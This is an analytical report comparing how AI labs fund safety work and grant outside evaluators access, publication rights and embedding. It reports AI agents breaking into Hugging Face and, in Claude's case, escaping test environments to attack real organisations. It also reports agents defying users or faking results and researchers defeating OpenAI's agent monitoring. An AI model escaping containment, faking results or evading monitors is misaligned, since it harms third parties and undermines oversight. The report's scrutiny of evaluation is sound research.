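The last row applies the safety target that Bengio and colleagues proposed. A lab that met it would spend more than nine times as much in a year as the Alignment Project awarded to all 60 of its projects. For a lab that spent $10 billion on research and development, every other percentage in the table would be one-tenth as large. OpenAI's contribution would be 1.5 percent of annual revenue for a lab that earned $500 million, and a smaller share for a lab that earned more.

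Only a small share of Britain's public research money goes to AI safety either. UK AISI's £66 million in 2025/26 was about 0.5 percent of the £13.9 billion that DSIT allocated to research and development that year. But DSIT also has to pay for everything from weather forecasting to space science, while the labs are building the systems that make safety research necessary.

### Why nobody knows what labs spend internally

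The labs' main contribution to safety research may well be the work of their own staff, but there is no reliable total for what they spend on it. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research. It also says that much of this work has to be closely integrated with building and releasing its models, which helps explain why the spending is hard to measure.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, $10 million testing it for dangerous abilities and $5 million studying its internal workings. The lab could report $115 million of safety spending. A critic could exclude the training, since customers also want a model that follows instructions, and count only $15 million. Both figures would be honest, but a lab that wanted to look responsible would prefer the larger one.

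The computing power used for safety research is also hard to value. A lab might value the chips its safety team uses at what they cost to run, or at what customers would have paid to use them, which could be several times more. Staff time is difficult to classify because people move between teams, and an engineer who builds a tool for spotting deception may also use it to fix ordinary bugs. Counting research papers avoids some of these problems, but it misses unpublished work and treats a short theoretical paper the same as an expensive experiment.

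Labs could make their figures more useful by reporting staff time and computing power for each of a few fixed categories, such as tests for dangerous abilities, alignment research and product safeguards. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the labs had sorted their projects honestly. Even then, the figures would measure effort rather than results, and a lab that kept its findings secret could report the same figures as one that published them.

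## Scored comparisons of the labs

Outsiders lack reliable spending figures, so they have to compare labs by what the companies publish and promise. Three groups have scored labs on this basis. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades safety practice in general. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. Researchers at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. All three assessments cover some of the ways labs deal with outsiders, but none set out to measure engagement alone.

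### How FLI grades the companies

The Summer 2026 edition of FLI's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. FLI's staff gathered evidence from company documents, research papers, test results and press reports, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against each other, but they could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

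The risk assessment and information sharing domains concern outsiders most directly. Three of the six risk assessment indicators cover independent review of a company's safety evaluations, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report faults. The ten information sharing indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, reports serious incidents to governments and takes part in voluntary schemes. Support for outside researchers, such as grants and fellowships, counts towards the existential safety domain.

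| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Risk assessment, Summer 2026 | Information sharing, Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | D | Yes |
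| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | D | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | No |

FLI's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the text of FLI's report gives it a C+. The C fits the grading scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C since the Winter 2025 edition because its score slipped by 0.03. That change is too little to mean much. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Meta was the only company whose score rose, and it moved from sixth place to fourth.

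On risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+, the grade Google DeepMind had already received in Winter 2025. FLI now ranks OpenAI first in this domain, partly for the variety of its external testing. But the reviewers noted that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. On information sharing, Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B-, and xAI fell from a C to a D.

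Some of the movement in scores may come from changes in the index. FLI added two indicators, on military use and on companies' responses to safety incidents. Two of the eight Winter reviewers left the panel and one new reviewer joined. A different panel could easily shift an average by a few hundredths of a point, though probably not by half a point.

### Who answered the survey

Five of the nine companies answered FLI's survey, which had 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing and six on external testing before release. For the first time, FLI also asked about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company.

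xAI had answered in Winter 2025 but did not this time, while Meta did the reverse. Their grades moved accordingly. xAI lost most ground in governance, where whistleblowing policies count heavily, and in information sharing. Meta gained most in information sharing. Answering is itself one of the information sharing indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Some of the change in both companies' scores may therefore reflect who filled in a form. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers found serious gaps in xAI's published tests.

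In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first, and that this "shows that they care". Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, out of eight in Winter 2025 and nine in Summer 2026, so participation did not grow between them, though the longer trend may be encouraging.

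### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. They scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. The whole team discussed the remaining scores. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague, which made it hard to decide, for example, what counts as "empowering" a safety team.

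OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80.0 percent and Google at 76.7 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent.

Eight of the 16 companies met the indicator for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Anthropic met it by describing its work with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming event. Companies did not have to show that their testers had deep access, chose their own questions or could publish their findings, so a company with purely nominal engagement could earn the point.

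A score of zero can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no point because they found no relevant evidence of external red-teaming, but their notes on another indicator say that Amazon reported using external red-teaming without giving the results. These two notes are hard to reconcile. Amazon may have deserved the point, or its statement may have had too little detail to count.

*Information sharing.* All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Far fewer shared anything that was not already public:

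- Nine companies shared information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with a government, through their 2024 agreements with the institute.

Companies were thus much more likely to inform their competitors than to inform a government. This has probably changed since, because Google and Microsoft reached similar agreements in May 2026. If each received the extra point, Google would rise to 80 percent and Microsoft to 77 percent.

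The Frontier Model Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, but that explains at most a fifth of the gap. The members are mostly large companies that build frontier models, and they had more to report than a company like Salesforce.

Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and looked for something more under information sharing. They gave Meta credit in that category for sharing with other companies rather than with governments.

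The companies scored even lower on rewarding outsiders who find faults. Eight of the 16 earned no points for this commitment, which surprised the researchers because a reward attracts few people if it isn't publicized.

### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit with 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The SaferAI team scored the companies' written promises, rating firm commitments higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

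These scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The frameworks' promises about outside review and disclosure vary widely:

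- *External audits.* G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent for promising annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 percent for roughly annual reviews, which would check whether it had followed its procedures but not whether they worked. OpenAI scored 50 percent. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10 percent.
- *Outside input into testing.* No company scored above 25 percent for letting third parties vet or help design its tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic scored 50 percent and OpenAI 25 percent for letting others repeat the tests, but both kept the choice to themselves.
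- *Sharing results.* This score covers disclosure to the public, governments and others. Anthropic scored 77 percent, OpenAI and Microsoft 64 percent, and Google DeepMind 43 percent. Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant authority if a model needed more than its basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed a material risk to public safety.
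- *Independent findings.* All 12 companies scored zero for promising to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

That last result matters most for substantive engagement, because a company could keep every promise in its framework, including annual audits, and still stop the public from reading an unfavourable report. A zero does not prove that companies suppress findings, since an individual contract might protect the evaluator, but outsiders cannot count on that protection unless the company has publicly promised it.

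SaferAI was partly scoring a framework it had helped to write when it assessed G42's, which came third overall and first on external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and the framework's promise of annual audits is easy to verify in the text. Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one that FLI's reviewers criticised for weakening the company's promise to pause development.

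### The rankings side by side

| Company | Safety practice in general (FLI, out of 9) | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments (out of 16) | Promises in safety frameworks (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 2.66 | 2nd, 80.0% | 1st, 34% |
| OpenAI | 2nd, 2.28 | 1st, 83.3% | 2nd, 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3rd, 2.01 | 3rd, 76.7% | 5th, 20% |
| Meta | 4th, 1.32 | Joint 5th, 66.7% | 4th, 21% |
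| Microsoft | Not graded | 4th, 73.3% | Joint 6th, 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | Joint 5th, 66.7% | Joint 6th, 18% |
| xAI | 7th, 0.65 | Did not sign | Joint 8th, 16% |
| Z.ai | 5th, 0.88 | Did not sign | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6th, 0.87 | Did not sign | No framework |
| DeepSeek | 8th, 0.47 | Did not sign | No framework |
| Mistral | 9th, 0.33 | Did not sign | No framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, but their order means very little. OpenAI met 25 of the White House indicators and Anthropic met 24, including four for watermarking sound and images, which its models did not produce. In the frameworks study, the two companies are one percentage point apart.

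The agreement among the three groups is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. FLI's reviewers assigned the grades for safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. All three groups also relied heavily on the companies' own publications, so a lab with a large communications team could do well in all three comparisons.

The order of Google DeepMind and Meta depends on whether a study scores only their promises or also their conduct. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific ways a disaster could unfold and commits more firmly to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework often leaves such matters to the company's discretion. FLI also considers the companies' research, tests and public record, and puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

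Similarly, Microsoft scored well for promising to share test results, but Wang and colleagues found insufficient evidence that it had used external red-teamers. The frameworks study came later, so Microsoft's practice may have improved by then.

xAI's draft framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without the usual document describing a model's tests and limits. The draft also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left out the thresholds without noting the change.

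The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, uses 100 indicators to score what developers disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. A high disclosure score would not by itself mean that outsiders can examine an unreleased model.

### How far to trust the scores

All three methods reward disclosure. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has simply published little about them. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. Apple may have done more than its score of 13 percent reflects. The researchers still argue that companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or profits. Using only company documents also treats every company alike, since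 each can raise its score by publishing more.

This bias matters less when comparing labs' engagement than when comparing their safety. If a lab lets outsiders test its models but nobody can find out the terms, the public has learned little, so a low score for openness is fair. Concluding from this that the lab's models are more dangerous would be unfair.

Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, perhaps partly because their government issues the rules and standards they follow. FLI tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain.

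FLI says it has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a positive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them, and underrate companies that do more than they write down. They say only independent audits could distinguish the two.

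Grades are averages, so a company can treat evaluators well on one point and still receive a low grade. In Winter 2025, FLI praised Z.ai for allowing evaluators to publish their results without censorship, which none of the 12 companies in the frameworks study had promised to do. Z.ai's overall grade that winter was a D, and its latest grade for risk assessment is an F. Those grades may be deserved, because freedom to publish matters little if a company offers few tests or documents to examine. But they don't show how Z.ai treats evaluators.

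*Open models.* Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. The complaint has some merit. FLI counts downloadable models as a form of access for researchers, but only within one of its 37 indicators. In another, it assesses whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once users have their own copy.

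But openness does not explain most of Mistral's result. FLI criticised Mistral for scoring poorly on safety tests, playing down the risks of advanced AI and not publishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release downloadable models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Outsiders receive downloadable models too late to influence the decision to release them.

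Axios noted that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. FLI says it chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

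These views could matter most in the existential safety domain, where no company scored above a D+. If we leave out that domain and average the other five letter grades, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart, change places. The reviewers' concerns may therefore have lowered the grades without much affecting the ranking, although the same reviewers also graded other domains.

FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one strict reviewer pulled down an average. The other two studies published a reason for every score, which makes their scores easier to challenge, as the conflicting notes on Amazon show. A company that thinks it deserved a point can say exactly which reasoning it disputes.

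## What outside evaluators were allowed to see and publish

The best comparison of labs' terms for outside testing of their models is in the evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected for its Summer 2026 index. The five labs that answered FLI's survey gave the most detail, each about one flagship model. Evaluators might describe the same arrangements differently.

### Testing before release

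Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside tests of its GLM-5 model before release. The other four labs had commissioned outside tests of their own models, on terms that varied widely between labs.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders involved | US and UK government institutes, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | UK AISI | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others |
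| Version of the model | Early and near-final versions; helpful-only access | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning visible for some tests | Safety filters off | Helpful-only access |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Query limits | Higher than customers', but capped | Not stated | Higher than customers', but capped | Higher than customers', but capped |
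| Payment | Offered to all, though some decline; free credits | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Publication of pre-release findings | Needs OpenAI's approval | After company review and possible redaction | Google DeepMind's own summary | Not stated; Meta summarised Apollo's findings |
| Timing | After broad internal use | Not stated | Not stated | Before broad internal use |

OpenAI and Meta gave testers deeper access than Google DeepMind did. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field, but the model was still trained to refuse harmful requests, unlike a helpful-only model. FLI's survey also listed two deeper options, unrestricted fine-tuning and direct access to a model's weights or activations, but none of the three labs that answered the question chose either. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, most of these testers had little more than black-box access,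 though to an unusually compliant model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes activations in what evaluators may need to see.

Besides the model, OpenAI showed UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. OpenAI told FLI that this access made it easier for UK AISI to find weak points.

Two to three weeks is at the short end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for even a limited audit. Query limits matter most when a fault is rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a tester who can run only 5,000 has about a 39 percent chance of seeing the failure. The labs did not tell FLI how large their query limits were, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for any real test.

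OpenAI said the two government institutes and METR had no financial ties to it and did not depend on its business. It listed Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular only as having no governance ties, which suggests that they take OpenAI's money or rely on it as a customer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Good evaluators are also scarce. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity and prioritized a longer project with OpenAI.

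Once OpenAI has released a model, evaluators can test the public version and publish what they like. A confidentiality agreement covers findings from before the release. OpenAI pointed out that METR had published pre-release work after OpenAI reviewed it, and had reported making no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and limits, but it lets evaluators check its summaries for accuracy. Government institutes that test models sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

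Google DeepMind published only its own high-level summaries of the outside tests, so readers cannot check whether its reassuring statements match the results. It also told FLI that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model's documentation. Z.ai lets evaluators publish freely, but for one model it asked nobody to run tests, so that freedom made no difference.

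Outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended after many of OpenAI's own teams had started using the model, while Meta's outside testing ended before broad internal use. OpenAI's order makes sense if the main worry is what customers might do with a model. But OpenAI told FLI that a model with strong hacking skills could also be dangerous inside the company, because it might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tests tied to a public launch would have missed the model that mainly drove the attack, which was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

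### Reviews of the labs' own evaluations

Labs also run their own tests for dangerous abilities. FLI looked for outside reviews that verified the reported facts, judged the quality of the tests and assessed whether the lab had interpreted the results fairly. It found none for any of the nine flagship models.

At first sight METR's work contradicts this, because METR had published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by FLI's cut-off in early June 2026:

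- METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.
- In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version.
- In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of a broader risk report, on the danger that Anthropic's models could automate research and development.

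The difference is in scope. FLI assessed Claude Opus 4.7, which none of these reviews covered. Its indicator also concerns a lab's tests for dangerous abilities, whereas METR mostly judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about sabotage and automated research. FLI's finding is therefore correct within that scope, but it doesn't mean that no outsider had examined Anthropic's safety claims.

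The May review illustrates what outsiders can contribute. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

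Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended the original to readers. A lab with a veto over publication might have blocked this. But the review appeared after Anthropic had released the model, so it could improve the argument for the release but not change the release.

In the 2025 pilot, METR's reviewers had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and they warned that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

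The reviews continued after FLI's cut-off. In August, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could request an outside review of that month's risk report but had not. METR reviewed two of the report's sections in October and November, according to its *Updates*.

Other labs have also given METR internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally might escape their developers' control. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and saw non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to a summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Google thus gave METR more freedom to publish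 than FLI says it gave the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In October, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new weaknesses. Tests like this cover some of the internal risks that pre-release testing misses.

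METR does not accept payment for this work but takes free access and computing from the companies, according to its *Featured Research*. Refusing payment protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR produces so many of the published reviews that a mistake by METR, or a dispute between it and a lab, could leave the public with very little reliable outside evaluation.

Better access would not solve every problem with evaluations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said it was very difficult to make test results informative about untested situations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as researchers move from testing a single model to testing several agents together.

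### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access and its limits in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR and Redwood both published this report, so the two publications should count as one investigation.

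The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which the investigators pointed out left gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search. The investigators estimated that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board the agents had used. If OpenAI had refused to have them back, they would have had to rely on the much smaller first sample.

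OpenAI also raised the evaluators' processing limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute to 400 million. They used about $400,000 in free credits but took no payment. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or question the model that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had made that model unavailable to its own researchers too.

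OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The scope excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They could describe what the agents had done in one week, but could not determine whether it was part of a pattern or how training had produced it.

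Just before the investigation, METR had called for outside experts to get much broader access after serious incidents. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents had defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

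OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said they had noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

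OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and Wijk and colleagues made some changes. They acknowledged that some of their judgements about wording and redactions were influenced by worry that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this makes the report more credible, but it also shows how a lab can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it, since the evaluator depends on being invited back.

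*Analysis.* The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for them to read themselves. They delegated much of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents using that model had taken part in the incident. The assistants made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants had lied to them but could not rule it out. More time or staff would have helped here as much as wider access.

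The investigation came closer to substantive engagement than most pre-release testing does. The investigators obtained data that OpenAI had not initially offered, published detailed and embarrassing findings, and explained most of the restrictions on their work. OpenAI said the work had informed its own analysis. But OpenAI had no duty to respond to the findings, and the investigation's scope excluded decisions about safeguards and repairs, which the findings were most likely to affect.

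### When outside tests escape

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Kelly reports in *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs, Then Wrote Rules for Everyone* that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the live internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had deliberately reduced Claude's safeguards for the tests.

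In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. It also announced new security rules for evaluators. The halt was defensible, because testers need a model without safeguards, and such a model can do the most damage if their test environment leaks. But it shows why voluntary access is fragile, since the company that decides whether testing is safe enough to continue also has an interest in the results. An outside body could approve such pauses and set a date for testing to resume.

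Anthropic also had METR investigate its incidents, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Developers can give outsiders deeper access without sending them a dangerous model by bringing them into the company. Amodei offered in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, both companies had started embedding evaluators, but on different terms.

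Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It encouraged employees to speak to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may then tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

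These terms are much better than those in FLI's comparison, but they apply only to the top level of a three-level system. METR was the only evaluator at that level when the system began. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Tom's Guide called Accenture Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and said Anthropic would pay it directly for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione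 dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding Anthropic shares or receiving Anthropic funding. Accenture seems to fall short of that standard, though it may have more staff for a large assignment than a small non-profit.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offered them some of the resources its researchers use, potentially including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four have different tasks:

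- Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting what happens inside models, will analyse them during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
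- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.

Access to source code and training data would go well beyond what any lab reported to FLI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

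OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These grounds could cover most of what an assessor might request. METR's work will be narrower than the assessment it proposed in October, which called for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

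Employees' willingness to speak openly with outside evaluators matters as much as their permission to do so. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An embedded evaluator could get every document it asked for and still miss a problem that an engineer was afraid to mention in conversation.

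Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, under which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. That promise is easier to keep than Altman's, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made it too. The pilot may grow into what Altman described, but so far METR has better terms at Anthropic than any of the four organisations has at OpenAI.

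### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers will never work inside a lab, but some labs let outsiders report faults through bug bounty programmes. FLI found such programmes at five of the nine companies and none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

| Lab | What earns a reward | Top reward | What finders can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ways round its safeguards on biology; security flaws | $35,000 | That the programme exists and they took part |
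| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | Their findings, after Meta has had time to investigate |
| OpenAI | Ways round GPT-5.5's safeguards on biology (April to June 2026) | $25,000 | No prompts, answers or findings |
| Google | Faults and abuse in AI products, including "rogue actions" | $20,000 | Their findings, at a time they choose, with advance notice |
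| xAI | Ordinary security flaws, not the model's behaviour | $20,000 | Their findings, after the case closes |

Anthropic and OpenAI paid most for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. Both companies required confidentiality, so the public may never learn how often the safeguards failed. Google's programme was open to almost anyone and gave participants more control over publication, although they could lose the reward for some kinds of disclosure. FLI says in its summary that Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, but its detailed entry describes a programme restricted to privacy and security.

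Bounties direct researchers to the faults a lab wants to hear about. Someone who wants to study a different question, such as whether a chatbot encourages delusions, has to use an ordinary account and accept the terms of service. Those terms often prohibit behaviour that safety testing requires, such as trying to bypass safeguards or producing harmful text. A lab's automated systems may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, since both may type the same request.

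*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) described how fear of bans and lawsuits discouraged independent evaluation. Some companies ran access programmes, but they chose the participants and could favour friendly researchers.

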